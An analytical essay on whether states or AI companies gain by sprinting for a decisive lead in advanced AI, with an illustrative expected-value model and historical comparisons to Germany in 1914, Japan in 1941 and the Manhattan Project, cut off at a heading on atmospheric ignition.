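# Betting on a quick, decisive win in the race to advanced AI

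## What a bet on a quick win is, and when it pays

In the race to advanced AI, states and companies compete to build highly capable AI systems before their rivals do. The main states are the United States and China. A competitor can sprint, accepting extra cost and danger now to try to win early by being first to build a system that gives it a lasting lead. Or it can prepare for a long contest, in which no single breakthrough is decisive and the outcome depends on who can keep paying for chips, electricity and skilled people over many years.

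Governments have faced similar choices in war and in weapons programmes. In AI, the argument for a sprint became prominent in 2024. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits this mainly to two essays from that year, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article critical of the idea, sums up the reasoning as "win first, tidy up later". On this view, risks to privacy and security are tolerable if the sprint brings a lasting lead, because the winner can then impose rules from a position of strength, but the reasoning fails if the lead is temporary.

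### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last months or many years.

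The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage and decline to use it. The definition is very demanding. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that against a nuclear power, superintelligence would also have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

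The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" to mean scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other side to be stronger later. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two. Mateusz calls a Chinese strike on an American project close to success "pre-emptive", but it would be preventive, because its purpose would be to stop the United States from gaining a power it did not yet have.

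### Why a fast takeoff makes a lead worth more

Actors usually measure a lead in time, for example by saying that one laboratory is six months ahead of another. The value of the lead depends on the gap in capability, which depends on the pace of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year. A laboratory six months ahead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

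Bostrom gave a reason to expect the faster case. He argued that the speed of takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. At a point he called the crossover, much of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. The result may be an "intelligence explosion". According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to his chapter on this argument by a writer who does not accept it, Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. Aschenbrenner concluded that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

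It is harder to say whether a lead could be decisive in a slower takeoff, and one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, has argued both sides. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead, but if history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and companies can keep secrets for that long. He put the chance that a single project would reach a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

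Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was mistaken because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a strong wind supplies 90% of the acceleration of both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in time shrinks sharply. The wind stands for published research, which every project can use. If the leader produces only a small part of total progress, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo judged that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

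He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He guessed that a single company would probably have enough if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began. With the correction, fast progress favours the leader only to the extent that the leader's own unpublished work drives it. An intelligence explosion inside one laboratory would meet that condition, but a general acceleration across the whole field would not.

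Others reached a similar view for different reasons. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up, partly because commercial developers would license out copies of their systems. This would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

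### How a lead wears away

A state has to turn even a large technical lead into economic or military strength before the lead can be decisive, and this takes time. Katzke and Futerman see no guarantee that the leading state gains a decisive military advantage if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength may continue to depend on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

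They also question whether the race has a finishing line, which advocates of racing seem to imagine as a level of capability that gives its owner power over everyone below it. Such power may instead require a wide gap, with one side at level 30, say, while the other is at level 15. In that case, being first to each new level achieves little if the rival arrives shortly afterwards.

One way rivals can catch up soon after the leader is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of doing this across millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say this significantly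 shortened the firms' development times. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The agencies are a party to the rivalry, so their account of the scale calls for some caution. Distillation is an ordinary technique, though, and both governments treat it as a real source of advantage.

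Espionage goes further, because a thief who takes a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) has the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies generally stood at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can keep out the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. They thought no fix could close that gap within a few months.

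These channels work better in some takeoffs than in others. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so outsiders have much less to copy if a company keeps its best system for internal use. Stolen weights capture only one version of a model, and they lose value quickly if the leader's next system is much better and only weeks away. Copying and theft therefore reduce a lead most when progress is slow, which is also when a lead is worth least. There is a separate dispute over how large the American lead is now.

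### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are invented, and they serve only to show which way each one pushes.

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a catastrophe, such as loss of control, be worth minus C. A sprint wins at once with probability p and ends in catastrophe with probability r. Otherwise it leads to a long contest, which the actor wins with probability w′. The value of the sprint is

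p + (1 − p − r)w′ − rC.

A patient actor goes straight to the long contest. It runs a smaller risk of catastrophe, r₀, part of which comes from what its rivals deploy, and if it escapes that it wins with probability w. The value of patience is

(1 − r₀)w − r₀C.

For example, suppose that p = 0.4, r = 0.2, r₀ = 0.05 and w′ = w − 0.1. We set w′ below w because we assume that a failed sprint leaves the actor somewhat worse placed than if it had been patient from the start, since it has spent money on the wrong things and alarmed its rivals.

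| Chance of winning a long contest (w) | Patience, C = 1 | Sprint, C = 1 | Patience, C = 3 | Sprint, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.615 | 0.44 | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.36 | 0.325 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.235 | 0.28 | 0.135 | −0.12 |

With C = 1, an actor with a 70% chance of winning a long contest does clearly better by being patient, while one with a 30% chance does better by sprinting. The two strategies break even when that chance, w, is about 0.38. The sprint has the same odds and the same danger for both actors, but the one that expects to win a long contest has more to lose by gambling.

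The speed of takeoff matters mainly because it changes p. If a fast takeoff raises p to 0.6, the break-even point rises to about 0.57, and an actor with a slightly better than even chance of winning a long contest should still sprint. If slow progress and copying cut p to 0.2, the break-even point falls to about 0.05, and only an actor with almost no chance of winning a long contest gains from sprinting.

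The danger matters as much. With C = 3, the sprint is never worthwhile, whatever w is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed 1, since extinction could outweigh any strategic gain. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that a government might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if it found falling behind a rival unacceptable, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than nuclear war. For an official who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, C is in effect 0, and the break-even point rises to about 0.65.

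Advocates of a sprint have a good argument that a lead can reduce the danger. Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and use the time to make its systems safe. If that halved r to 0.1, the sprint would be the better bet (at C = 1) for any actor with less than about a two-thirds chance of winning a long contest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would work out so well. The leader would have to want to use its lead for safety, and the rival would have to refrain from a preventive war in the meantime, but a technical lead doesn't guarantee either political choice.

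The main weakness of the calculation is that it ignores how the rival might respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the danger of a race, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better reply to either move, since 4 exceeds 3 and 1 exceeds 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, that one side's restraint can make the other side's restraint more likely. They say they are unsure what an actor should do if its rival were certain to race.

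### Three questions for each case

Nobody who has had to make this choice knew the values of p, r or w. Decision-makers guessed at them, often under pressure and sometimes with an interest in the answer. For each case, historical or current, it is therefore worth asking the following:

- How likely was the quick win, judged by what the actor could have known at the time?
- What danger did the actor accept for the sake of it, and did anyone try to estimate that danger?
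- How did the actor judge its staying power, meaning its ability to keep competing in a long contest if the quick win failed?

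## Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Germany went to war in August 1914, and Japan in December 1941, against enemies with more people, more industry and better access to raw materials. Each planned to win its opening campaigns quickly, and in each country officers or officials had warned that a long war would probably go badly. Both countries lost. Their war plans, memoranda and diaries make it possible to compare what the leaders planned with what they privately expected.

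### The German plan

Germany lay between France and Russia, which had been allies since the 1890s. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who led the General Staff until 1888, defeated France in the war of 1870–71 and within a few years thought a war on two fronts inevitable. Germany then made the problem worse by starting to build a battle fleet in 1898. The fleet took money from the army and turned Britain into a third possible enemy, as the historian Oliver Stein explains in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

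Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891, hoped to exploit the difference in speed between the two neighbours. Russia mobilised slowly, and in 1905 it was also weak from revolution and from its defeat by Japan. Germany might therefore beat France before the Russian army arrived in strength. The obstacle was the line of fortresses along the French border from Belfort to Verdun, which would take too long to besiege. In a memorandum of December 1905, translated as *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, he proposed to go round it:

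1. Assemble most of the army in the west, between Metz and Wesel: 23 army corps, 12½ reserve corps and 8 cavalry divisions. A much smaller force would hold off the Russians.
2. With a few more corps, attack Nancy, in front of the fortress of Toul, to draw French troops there.
3. Wheel the main force through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, all of them neutral, with the greatest strength on the outer, right-hand side. Shut the Belgian army up in Antwerp.
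4. Enter northern France behind the fortresses. If the French made a stand on the rivers Aisne and Oise, send part of the army round the west and south of Paris.
5. Destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation and turn the troops east against Russia.

According to Stein, the staff never worked out the part of the plan that dealt with Russia.

Schlieffen admitted that whatever Germany prepared, it would be too weak to continue around Paris, because an attacker loses strength as it advances while the defender gains it. He reckoned that the advance on the Aisne, the Oise and Paris needed 33½ corps, more than a third of them to get round the city and enclose it. Some of these corps did not exist. He wanted Germany to raise at least eight new ones, and complained that France had 995 battalions in its field army from a population of 39 million, while Germany had only 971 from 56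 million.

Terence Zuber, an American officer and historian, concluded in 1999 that the memorandum was never a real war plan and that Schlieffen wrote it to win money for a larger army. According to Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), a blog of notes on academic articles, Zuber's evidence is that Schlieffen included units Germany did not have, never tested the plan in a war game, and kept the document among his private papers. Many historians reject this conclusion. Whatever Schlieffen intended, his successor sent the main German force through Belgium.

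That successor, the elder Moltke's nephew Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, took over in 1906. He put eight newly formed divisions into the defence of Alsace-Lorraine and left the Netherlands out of the invasion. Avoiding the Netherlands narrowed the route through Belgium, so the army would have to seize the fortress of Liège in the first days of a war, which left less time for diplomacy. In 1913 he cancelled the alternative plan for a deployment in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France. Civilian leaders approved the operational planning rather than having it imposed on them by the generals.

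Germany's prospect of a quick victory lasted six weeks. The Germans broke off their offensive at the Battle of the Marne in September 1914 because their troops were exhausted and they had too few divisions. Years of trench warfare followed.

### Russian rearmament and the problem of supplies

From about 1910, German intelligence reported that Russia was learning to mobilise faster, which undermined the plan's main assumption. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be so strong that Germany would have little chance of winning. Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and 1913, but the staff did not expect to keep up.

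*The "War Council" (December 1912)* (Müller, 1912) is a diary entry by the chief of the Kaiser's naval cabinet. It describes a meeting at the palace on 8 December, called after Britain had warned that it would help France if Germany attacked. Moltke told the Kaiser that he considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who was in charge of building the fleet, wanted to wait another year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

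Müller's diary only partly supports the historians who cite the meeting as proof that Germany planned the war of 1914. Müller thought the meeting had produced almost no results, and noted that Moltke did not go on to propose an ultimatum that would start a war. But Moltke had not changed his mind by May 1914. Mental Floss quotes him telling the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it could "still more or less pass the test".

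A long war would also threaten Germany's supplies of food and raw materials, many of which it imported by sea and Britain could cut off. Moltke, the chief of staff, feared such a war and spared the Netherlands partly so that a neutral neighbour could serve as an economic "windpipe" during a blockade. He also pressed for long-term stockpiles, but the Prussian War Ministry, which was responsible for them, blocked his plans. Officials there thought modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. Only the Kaiser had the job of coordinating military, political and economic planning, and he was not equal to it. Germany therefore went to war with a supply system designed for a short conflict.

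### Did German leaders expect to win quickly?

For decades, the usual view was that Germany went to war in 1914 expecting a quick victory. L. L. Farrar called this belief the "short-war illusion". It rested largely on the war of 1870, when the Prussians used railways to defeat a French army that had looked just as strong on paper. Modern transport seemed to favour whoever moved first. *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*, published by the American defence think tank CSBA, describes the belief as a cause of the war because it let governments imagine that they could reach their goals with little sacrifice.

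In the 1980s the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder took the argument further. They described a "cult of the offensive" before 1914, in which soldiers and statesmen greatly overrated attack even though machine guns and rapid-fire artillery had made defence much stronger. Van Evera argued that a state that believes attack is easy will fear a surprise attack and expect to gain a lot by moving first. It will also see a small shift in the balance of forces as a threat to its survival, and so be tempted to fight before the shift is complete. Snyder argued that armies favoured the offensive because it let a general staff fight the war it had rehearsed and justified larger budgets and more independence from civilians.

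Stein agrees that armies across Europe shared the cult of the offensive. Many officers had studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which the Japanese attacked entrenched positions, suffered terrible losses and won. The officers took this as proof that a determined attack could still succeed.

*The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) rejects most of this picture. It argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", wanting to dominate the continent and knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Lieber relied on newer archival research, especially by Stig Förster. According to Knowledge Should Be Free, the evidence includes the elder Moltke's warning that he was very unlikely to repeat his victory over France because other countries now had railways too. Schlieffen never found an attack that decisively defeated France in his war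 games. Senior staff officers wrote that if the first campaign failed, the war would turn into prolonged attrition. Some of the officers who understood this best were among the most eager for war.

The younger Moltke's words fit Lieber's account. He told his wife in a 1905 letter, quoted in a Macmillan textbook, that he expected a "long, weary struggle" against a country that would not accept defeat until its people's whole strength was broken. On 29 July 1914 he wrote to Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg that the coming war would destroy almost all of European civilisation for decades. He also warned in the letter that France and Russia were preparing faster than Germany and that the military situation was worsening daily (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

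Neither account fits everyone. Schlieffen, his students and the War Ministry thought a short war possible or even necessary. Moltke did not, and neither did Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, two leading military writers of the time. All of them wanted a powerful offensive. The missing stockpiles count against Lieber's stronger claim, because a government nearly certain of a long war would have had strong reason to overrule the War Ministry. Moltke directed the attack, and his letters make it hard to maintain that he was under an illusion. Most plausibly, he thought a quick victory over France was doubtful but still preferred trying for one to waiting, because he expected the odds to get worse every year.

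How such a war could have been prevented depends on which account is right. If German leaders were mistaken about modern war, better analysis might have stopped them. If they attacked because they expected Germany to decline, accurate reports of Russian rearmament made an attack more likely.

### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The American government froze Japanese assets, and in August the freeze became a complete embargo on oil. Britain and the Dutch colonial government followed with their own restrictions.

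The embargo limited how long Japan could wait to go to war. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the Naval General Staff, told Emperor Hirohito at the end of July that Japan's oil would last about two years in peace and eighteen months in war. The emperor asked whether Japan could expect a victory as complete as the one over the Russian fleet in 1905. Nagano answered that he was not sure Japan would win at all. He still favoured an early war, because every month of talks used up fuel the fleet would need if they failed.

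American shipbuilding set another deadline. Congress had voted for a huge naval expansion in July 1940, and the Japanese navy expected its strength to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Germany had similarly feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, but Japan could also measure its own decline by its shrinking oil stocks.

Several studies in 1941 examined the consequences of a long war for Japan. The best known came from the Total War Research Institute, which the government had set up to train promising officials, officers and company employees. That summer the students formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war for the resources of South-East Asia, using data from their own ministries and firms. They concluded that Japan would win the first battles and then lose the war. It could seize the oilfields, but it would lose so many ships that it could not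 bring the oil home. The war would drag on, and the Soviet Union would eventually join it.

The students presented these findings in late August to Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro and his ministers. According to Inose Naoki, who later interviewed former students for a book about the institute, the war minister, General Tojo Hideki, called their work a desk exercise and said that real wars are decided by things nobody foresees. He added that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, but had won.

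In the army's own economic studies, economists under Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro compared the resources of the likely opponents and put the economic war potential of Britain and the United States at roughly twenty times Japan's. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Combined Fleet, had warned Konoe in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence at all in the second and third years. Yamamoto then planned the attack on Pearl Harbor because he thought that if Japan had to fight, its only chance was to break American morale at the start.

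Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December. Japan's leaders had heard the forecasts, and few claimed that their country could outproduce the United States. Three considerations seem to have outweighed the warnings.

Japan's leaders chose war partly because the alternative also looked bad. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and the army refused to give up what it had fought four years for. Without a deal, the oil would run out and Japan would have to accept American terms later, from a weaker position. Nagano compared the country to a patient who will certainly die without an operation and may survive with one. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki explains the choice with prospect theory, which holds that people facing a certain loss often prefer a gamble that might avoid it, even when the gamble is worse on average. On this explanation, the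 gloomy studies helped the case for war by making the losses from waiting look certain.

Japan's leaders also had a theory of how the war might end, although it was a weak one. A policy paper of November 1941 proposed to seize the resources of Southeast Asia, build a defensible and self-sufficient empire, help Germany force Britain out of the war, and wait for the Americans to lose the will to continue. Japan hoped for a quick conquest in Asia followed by a negotiated peace, and did not expect to conquer the United States. The plan depended on a German victory, which Japan could do little to bring about. The Soviet counteroffensive outside Moscow began in the same week as the attack on Pearl Harbor.

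The third was that no institution would take responsibility for refusing to go to war. The navy had justified its budget for years by preparing to fight the United States, and its leaders were reluctant to tell the cabinet that it could not do so. In October the navy minister left the decision to Konoe, and Konoe resigned.

Japan's leaders, by their own figures, faced a low chance of success and enormous danger. They judged Japan's ability to sustain a long war fairly accurately, but this did not make them patient. In the sprint-or-patience calculation, an actor with poor prospects in a long contest has little to lose by gambling, and Japan's leaders reasoned in much the same way. They did not seriously consider a third option, a settlement on American terms, although it would have harmed Japan far less than the war did.

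### Quick wins that worked

John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) found that the prospect of resistance by non-nuclear forces usually deters an attacker who foresees a war of attrition, but tends to fail if the attacker sees a way to win quickly and with few losses. In the autumn of 1939, for example, Hitler wanted to attack in the west, but his generals resisted because they expected their plan to produce little more than another stalemate like that of 1914. Early in 1940 the staff adopted a new plan to send tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. The generals then came round, although the two sides' forces had changed much less than their expectations of how the attack would go.

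Mearsheimer studied attacks that governments considered and put off as well as those they launched, so his evidence is better than a list of disasters. But his argument doesn't explain every case. Japan expected rapid conquests in 1941 but no rapid defeat of the United States, and 1914 also fits poorly if Lieber is right about Germany. Mearsheimer allowed for such exceptions, since a government may attack despite poor odds when it finds the political consequences of doing nothing intolerable.

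Most writing on short-war thinking relies on wars that went wrong. The Dignified Rant (2023), a military affairs blog, quotes an article that calls quick, decisive victories "the exception rather than the norm", but the passage offers a few examples on each side and no count. Quick victories are easy to find. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel defeated a coalition of Arab states in less than a week in 1967. Freedman (2025), in *The Age of Forever Wars*, adds India's defeat of Pakistan in 13 days in 1971. The lists leave out wars that never began because a government doubted its plan.

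The available data do not support a simple rule against short-war plans. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found in *How Does It End?* (2022) that about a quarter of wars between states since 1946 ended within a month and another quarter within a year. Those that went on longer lasted more than a decade on average, often with only sporadic fighting. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that states that start wars win more often than they lose. These figures need some care because a short war may end in a draw or in the attacker's defeat, and small border wars count as much as world wars. States also tend to start wars they have good reason to expect to win.

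In the quick victories of 1866 and 1967, the attacker could reach and destroy the main enemy forces and did not need the enemy's total surrender. Prussia took no territory from Austria itself and made peace soon after its main victory. Freedman similarly argues that the Gulf War of 1991 went quickly partly because the United States wanted only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 lacked these advantages. The German attack could not reach Britain and left Russia for later. The Japanese could sink ships in Hawaii but could not reach the American shipyards that would replace them. Even Germany's victory in 1940 was incomplete, because Britain fought on.

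A quick victory can also lead a country to wrongly expect another. According to History News Network, the elder Moltke's victories at Königgrätz in 1866 and Sedan in 1870 misled the German officer corps, which ignored his warning that nobody could repeat them. Seventy years after Sedan, the fall of France encouraged Hitler to expect an equally rapid victory over the Soviet Union.

### From war plans to AI

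Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor develops a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory, frequently based on a new technology that it believes it has mastered first. In 1914 that technology was the railway, backed by German industry. AI could have the same effect because it speeds up war and may seem to offer a way to destroy an enemy's leadership or command systems in one blow. The article warns Washington and Beijing that a partial advantage in AI will not make victory quick or predictable.

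Freedman focuses more on why planners keep making short-war plans despite the record. The benefits of a short war are so obvious, he writes, that nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long one. An officer who admits that a war might drag on seems to doubt the armed forces. Planners therefore judge new technology by how much it speeds up victory on the battlefield, and AI appeals to them because of the prospect of decisions within seconds. If the profession rewards short-war plans, a plan like Schlieffen's is weak evidence that its author believed in it.

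Freedman considers planning for wars of indefinite length unrealistic, and many armed forces could not afford it. He instead wants governments to have a "theory of victory", a realistic account of how military action would produce a political result, with aims modest enough to achieve. Japan's policy paper of November 1941 would fail that test, because Japan had no way to make the United States negotiate.

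In *The Real Thucydides Trap*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Rovner (2026) compares the United States and China with Athens and Sparta in 431 BC. Athens was dominant at sea and Sparta on land, and each hoped to win without facing the other's main force. Athens had money for three years of fighting, but the war lasted 27. China today is the leading land power in East Asia and the United States the leading sea power, so neither has an obvious way to defeat the other's main forces.

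In Rovner's account, China and the United States both plan to win early. Chinese doctrine calls for crippling American satellites and networks and striking bases across the region in the first volley. American doctrine relies on opening strikes against command posts and communications. Rovner cites a March 2026 RAND study, which found that Chinese military writers hoped for AI that could control many weapons at once and carry out saturation attacks. His American examples are the January 2026 raid on Venezuela and the bombing of Iran, though he warns against drawing confidence from operations against weak opponents. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran, but the Iranian government had still not given in when he wrote.

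Rovner also suggests that belief in a quick victory helps leaders cope with the psychological weight of going to war. If so, leaders may adopt the belief after deciding to fight, and they will not give it up easily. He would like American officials to boast less about their technology, because boasting may persuade China that it has to shoot first in a crisis.

These arguments depend partly on a disputed version of history. The Brookings article attributes the Schlieffen Plan to overconfidence, an account that Lieber attacked. Neiberg (2018), in *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War*, warns that people often search the past for lessons that confirm what they already believe. Sober analysis of AI's limits should help if overconfidence caused the war. But if the cause was fear of decline, officials should worry at least as much about a government that believes its chance is running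 out, because it might attack even without expecting an easy victory.

All three authors are also writing about AI as a weapon in a war. The analogy is weaker for a race to build AI. A war plan has an enemy to defeat, and a war usually ends when one side surrenders or both agree to stop, but an AI race may have no agreed finish, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out.

A laboratory that fails to win quickly may also be left with more than a country whose invasion fails. Germany could not recover the men or the time it lost on the way to the Marne. A laboratory that spends heavily on a breakthrough and misses it still has its data centres, its staff and a better model than before, all useful in a long contest. This makes its bet less desperate than Germany's or Japan's, unless the attempt ends in catastrophe or uses up the laboratory's money.

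Failure is also harder to recognise in the AI race because the race has no clear finish. Moltke's offensive had visibly failed within six weeks, when the German army retreated from the Marne. If a new system does not give an AI developer a decisive lead, the developer's leaders can conclude that the next one will, and keep accepting the costs and dangers of a sprint for years.

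## The American atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949

The United States won the race to build an atomic bomb, which had a clearer finish than the race in AI. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union became the second country to do so in August 1949. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, was a sprint that succeeded, and some advocates of an AI sprint want the government to copy it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) advises some care with the comparison, because the project took place during a total war and its goal was a weapon.

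### Fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei could split. By the following spring, physicists in several countries had realised that each split might set off others, and that this chain reaction could power a bomb. Many of those who pressed Britain and America to act were refugees from the Nazis. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued in a 1940 memorandum that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon. They thought the best answer to a German bomb was the threat to retaliate with another, so Britain should start work quickly even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack.

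The American programme made slow progress until 1942. According to Ord, it spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. Fear of Germany was a major reason for the increase. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as the Americans. The assumption also suited Compton, since he was campaigning for a faster American effort.

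The Germans knew about as much as the Americans at that point, but they drew the opposite conclusion. In 1942 they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they could not spare, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. They continued reactor research but never turned it into an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

Germany might have gone further toward a bomb. Ord notes that its physicists achieved net neutron production in a reactor in April 1942, three months before the Americans, and that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. But Germany was short of outstanding scientists, partly because the Nazis had driven many out.

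The Americans greatly overestimated their German rivals, who in turn underestimated them. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German physicists in Allied custody believed they were far ahead until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. Time reported that Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the American search for a German bomb, told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

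### Why the work went on

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. Its agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the question as settled while there were reports that Germany had enough raw material.

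American officials gradually changed their account of the race with Germany. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one. In November, after searching captured laboratories and papers, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves still waited for final confirmation in the spring of 1945.

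Groves had a point, since agents can report that they have found no bomb project but can hardly prove that none exists, and a mistake could have been disastrous. But this reasoning has no natural stopping point. As Wellerstein puts it, a German bomb was so unacceptable that Groves could use the possibility to justify nearly anything.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. He worked in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, which he easily refuted, but they forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going.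 He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls him the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds, although historians have suggested that other reasons played a part.

Rotblat later listed the reasons others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The CERN Courier adds that many scientists were already worried about a nuclear arms race after the war, yet few questioned whether to continue. By then, stopping would also have meant halting a vast project whose workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944 and whose plants were starting to produce.

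Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing was still reasonable given what people knew at the time, because the worst outcome was Hitler alone having the bomb. Both can be right, since racing was a fair bet in 1942 but nobody had decided in advance what evidence would end it. By the time that evidence came, there were other reasons to continue the project.

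Better intelligence would not necessarily have slowed the race. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how serious the American one was.

### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

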